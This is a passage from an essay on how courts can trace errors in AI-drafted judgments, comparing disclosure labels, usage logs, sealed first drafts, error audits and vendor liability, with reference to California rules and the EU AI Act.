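| Disclosure | The judge used AI | Which parts it wrote |
| Logs | She signed two minutes after receiving the draft | What she thought about in that time |
| Kept first draft | The software omitted the phone and she did not add it | Whether she noticed |
| Audit | The software often omits such facts | Whether it did so in his case |
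| Vendor liability | Nothing about the judgment itself | Whether his conviction is sound |

Disclosing AI use is the easiest measure to adopt, but it provides the weakest evidence. It is useful mainly because lawyers who see the disclosure know to ask for the other records. That benefit would shrink if every judgment carried the same label.

Logs are better evidence that nobody reviewed the draft, especially if they show which documents the judge opened. If she never opened the witness statement about the returned phone, and the software's summary didn't mention the statement, she can hardly have considered it.

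The first draft is the best evidence of where an error came from. California already requires police to keep first drafts of AI-assisted reports. Judges have a stronger reason than police to object to such a rule, because courts traditionally keep drafts confidential so that judges can change their minds freely. A court could meet this objection by sealing the draft so that only the appeal court can open it. The first draft also reveals less about the judge's thinking than later versions would, since the software wrote it before the judge made any changes.

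An audit of many cases can't decide any individual case. But if an audit showed that the software left out mitigating facts in 8% of theft cases, an appeal court would have good reason to open Martin Keller's sealed draft. The finding could also prompt the court to re-examine other theft cases, including those of defendants who never appealed.

Holding vendors liable could compensate people who are harmed and give companies a reason to fix their products, but a claim would be hard to win, and even a successful one would not overturn a conviction. The company would invoke the rule that the signer is responsible, arguing that the judge reviewed and adopted the draft. The claimant would need the logs and the first draft to answer this. Courts could solve part of this problem with contracts that require vendors to meet accuracy targets, give access to records and pay for recurring faults.

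In the EU, how much an appellant can find out about an AI tool's role in a decision may depend on how the AI Act classifies the tool. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played. If a proofreading tool exempt from the high-risk category changed "may" to "must" in a judgment, neither this right nor the Act's duty to keep logs would apply. Makers of exempt tools could still have them record every change, as any word processor can.

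The Los Angeles court could start with an audit of the Learned Hand software. The court says it evaluates the software every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks, including accurate research and sound analysis, but it has not published numerical thresholds. If it does test the software on motions it has already decided, it has the original rulings and complete files for comparison. Its research attorneys could count the errors and omissions in 200 drafts and publish the results before the court uses the software in criminal cases.
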